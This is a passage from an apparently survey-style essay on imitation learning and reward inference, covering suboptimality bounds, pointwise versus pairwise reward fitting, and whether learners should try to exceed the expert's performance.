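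Kim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator's limit holds. Suppose a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and is within ε of optimal under one of these rewards. The best policy must then be nearly optimal under that reward too, with a gap of at most ε plus the sum of absolute differences between its occupancy measure and the mixture's. A second theorem doesn't require a near-optimal demonstrator, as long as the demonstrators are varied enough to rule out every badly wrong reward.

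They also construct data on which this bound is arbitrarily small, while a ranking-based estimator and a maximum-entropy estimator both return rewards that are wrong by a fixed amount. These are worst cases, and don't show that rankings usually fail. A constant reward always survives, so Kim and colleagues need further rules for choosing which surviving reward to optimise.

For problems with a single decision, there are now guarantees on the quality of choices learned from comparisons. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that observes noisy numerical rewards for several actions in the same context. It can fit the rewards or the differences between them. Suppose customers rate deliveries, and rain lowers all the day's ratings by an amount the model can't represent. Fitting the ratings directly leaves an error term in the bound that more data won't remove.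 Fitting differences between deliveries on the same day cancels the effect of the rain, which is irrelevant to choosing between them. If the data cover the relevant actions well enough, a small error in the differences implies a small loss from acting on the learned reward.

Fitting the ratings directly can be more accurate than using differences if the rain's effect is small. With linear rewards, the deliveries on any one day may have such similar features that their differences provide little information about the weights.

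Some methods try to outperform the expert without further information about the cost. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds two bonuses to imitation, one for state-action pairs about which the learner is uncertain and one for states that deviate from the demonstrations. The algorithm scored higher than the experts on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. The paper's theory bounds the regret of optimistic, uncertainty-regularised policy optimisation, but it doesn't prove that seeking novelty lowers an arbitrary hidden cost. Reaching new states is a good way to score in many games, but a delivery robot that sought them out would enter some that the expert courier had good reason to avoid.

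### Whether to go beyond the expert

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes the expert's level as part of the task definition, since an imitation learner is in general not meant to find better solutions than the expert's. This limit can be useful in practice. For example, Christiano's video-game agent is supposed to play as well as possible "without doing anything a human wouldn't", a condition that the score alone doesn't capture. Similarly, the loud version of policy C looked better than the courier only to a robot that couldn't measure noise. A robot that stayed close to her actual behaviour would have avoided this mistake, although one that matched only her travel time and near-collisions might not have.

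Syed and Schapire think the learner shouldn't be limited to the expert's level, which seems right for their example of a bad driver. Christiano reports that many researchers concerned with AI safety have had little interest in imitation because it seems unable to scale beyond human ability. He thinks this limit is less strict than it looks, since experts can use AI systems themselves when they demonstrate. For example, a courier who plans her rounds with good routing software gives the robot better rounds to copy, and she can still reject a route she knows is bad. He worries more that imitating someone can be harder than achieving the same goal another way, as it was for the agent that couldn't collect the star.
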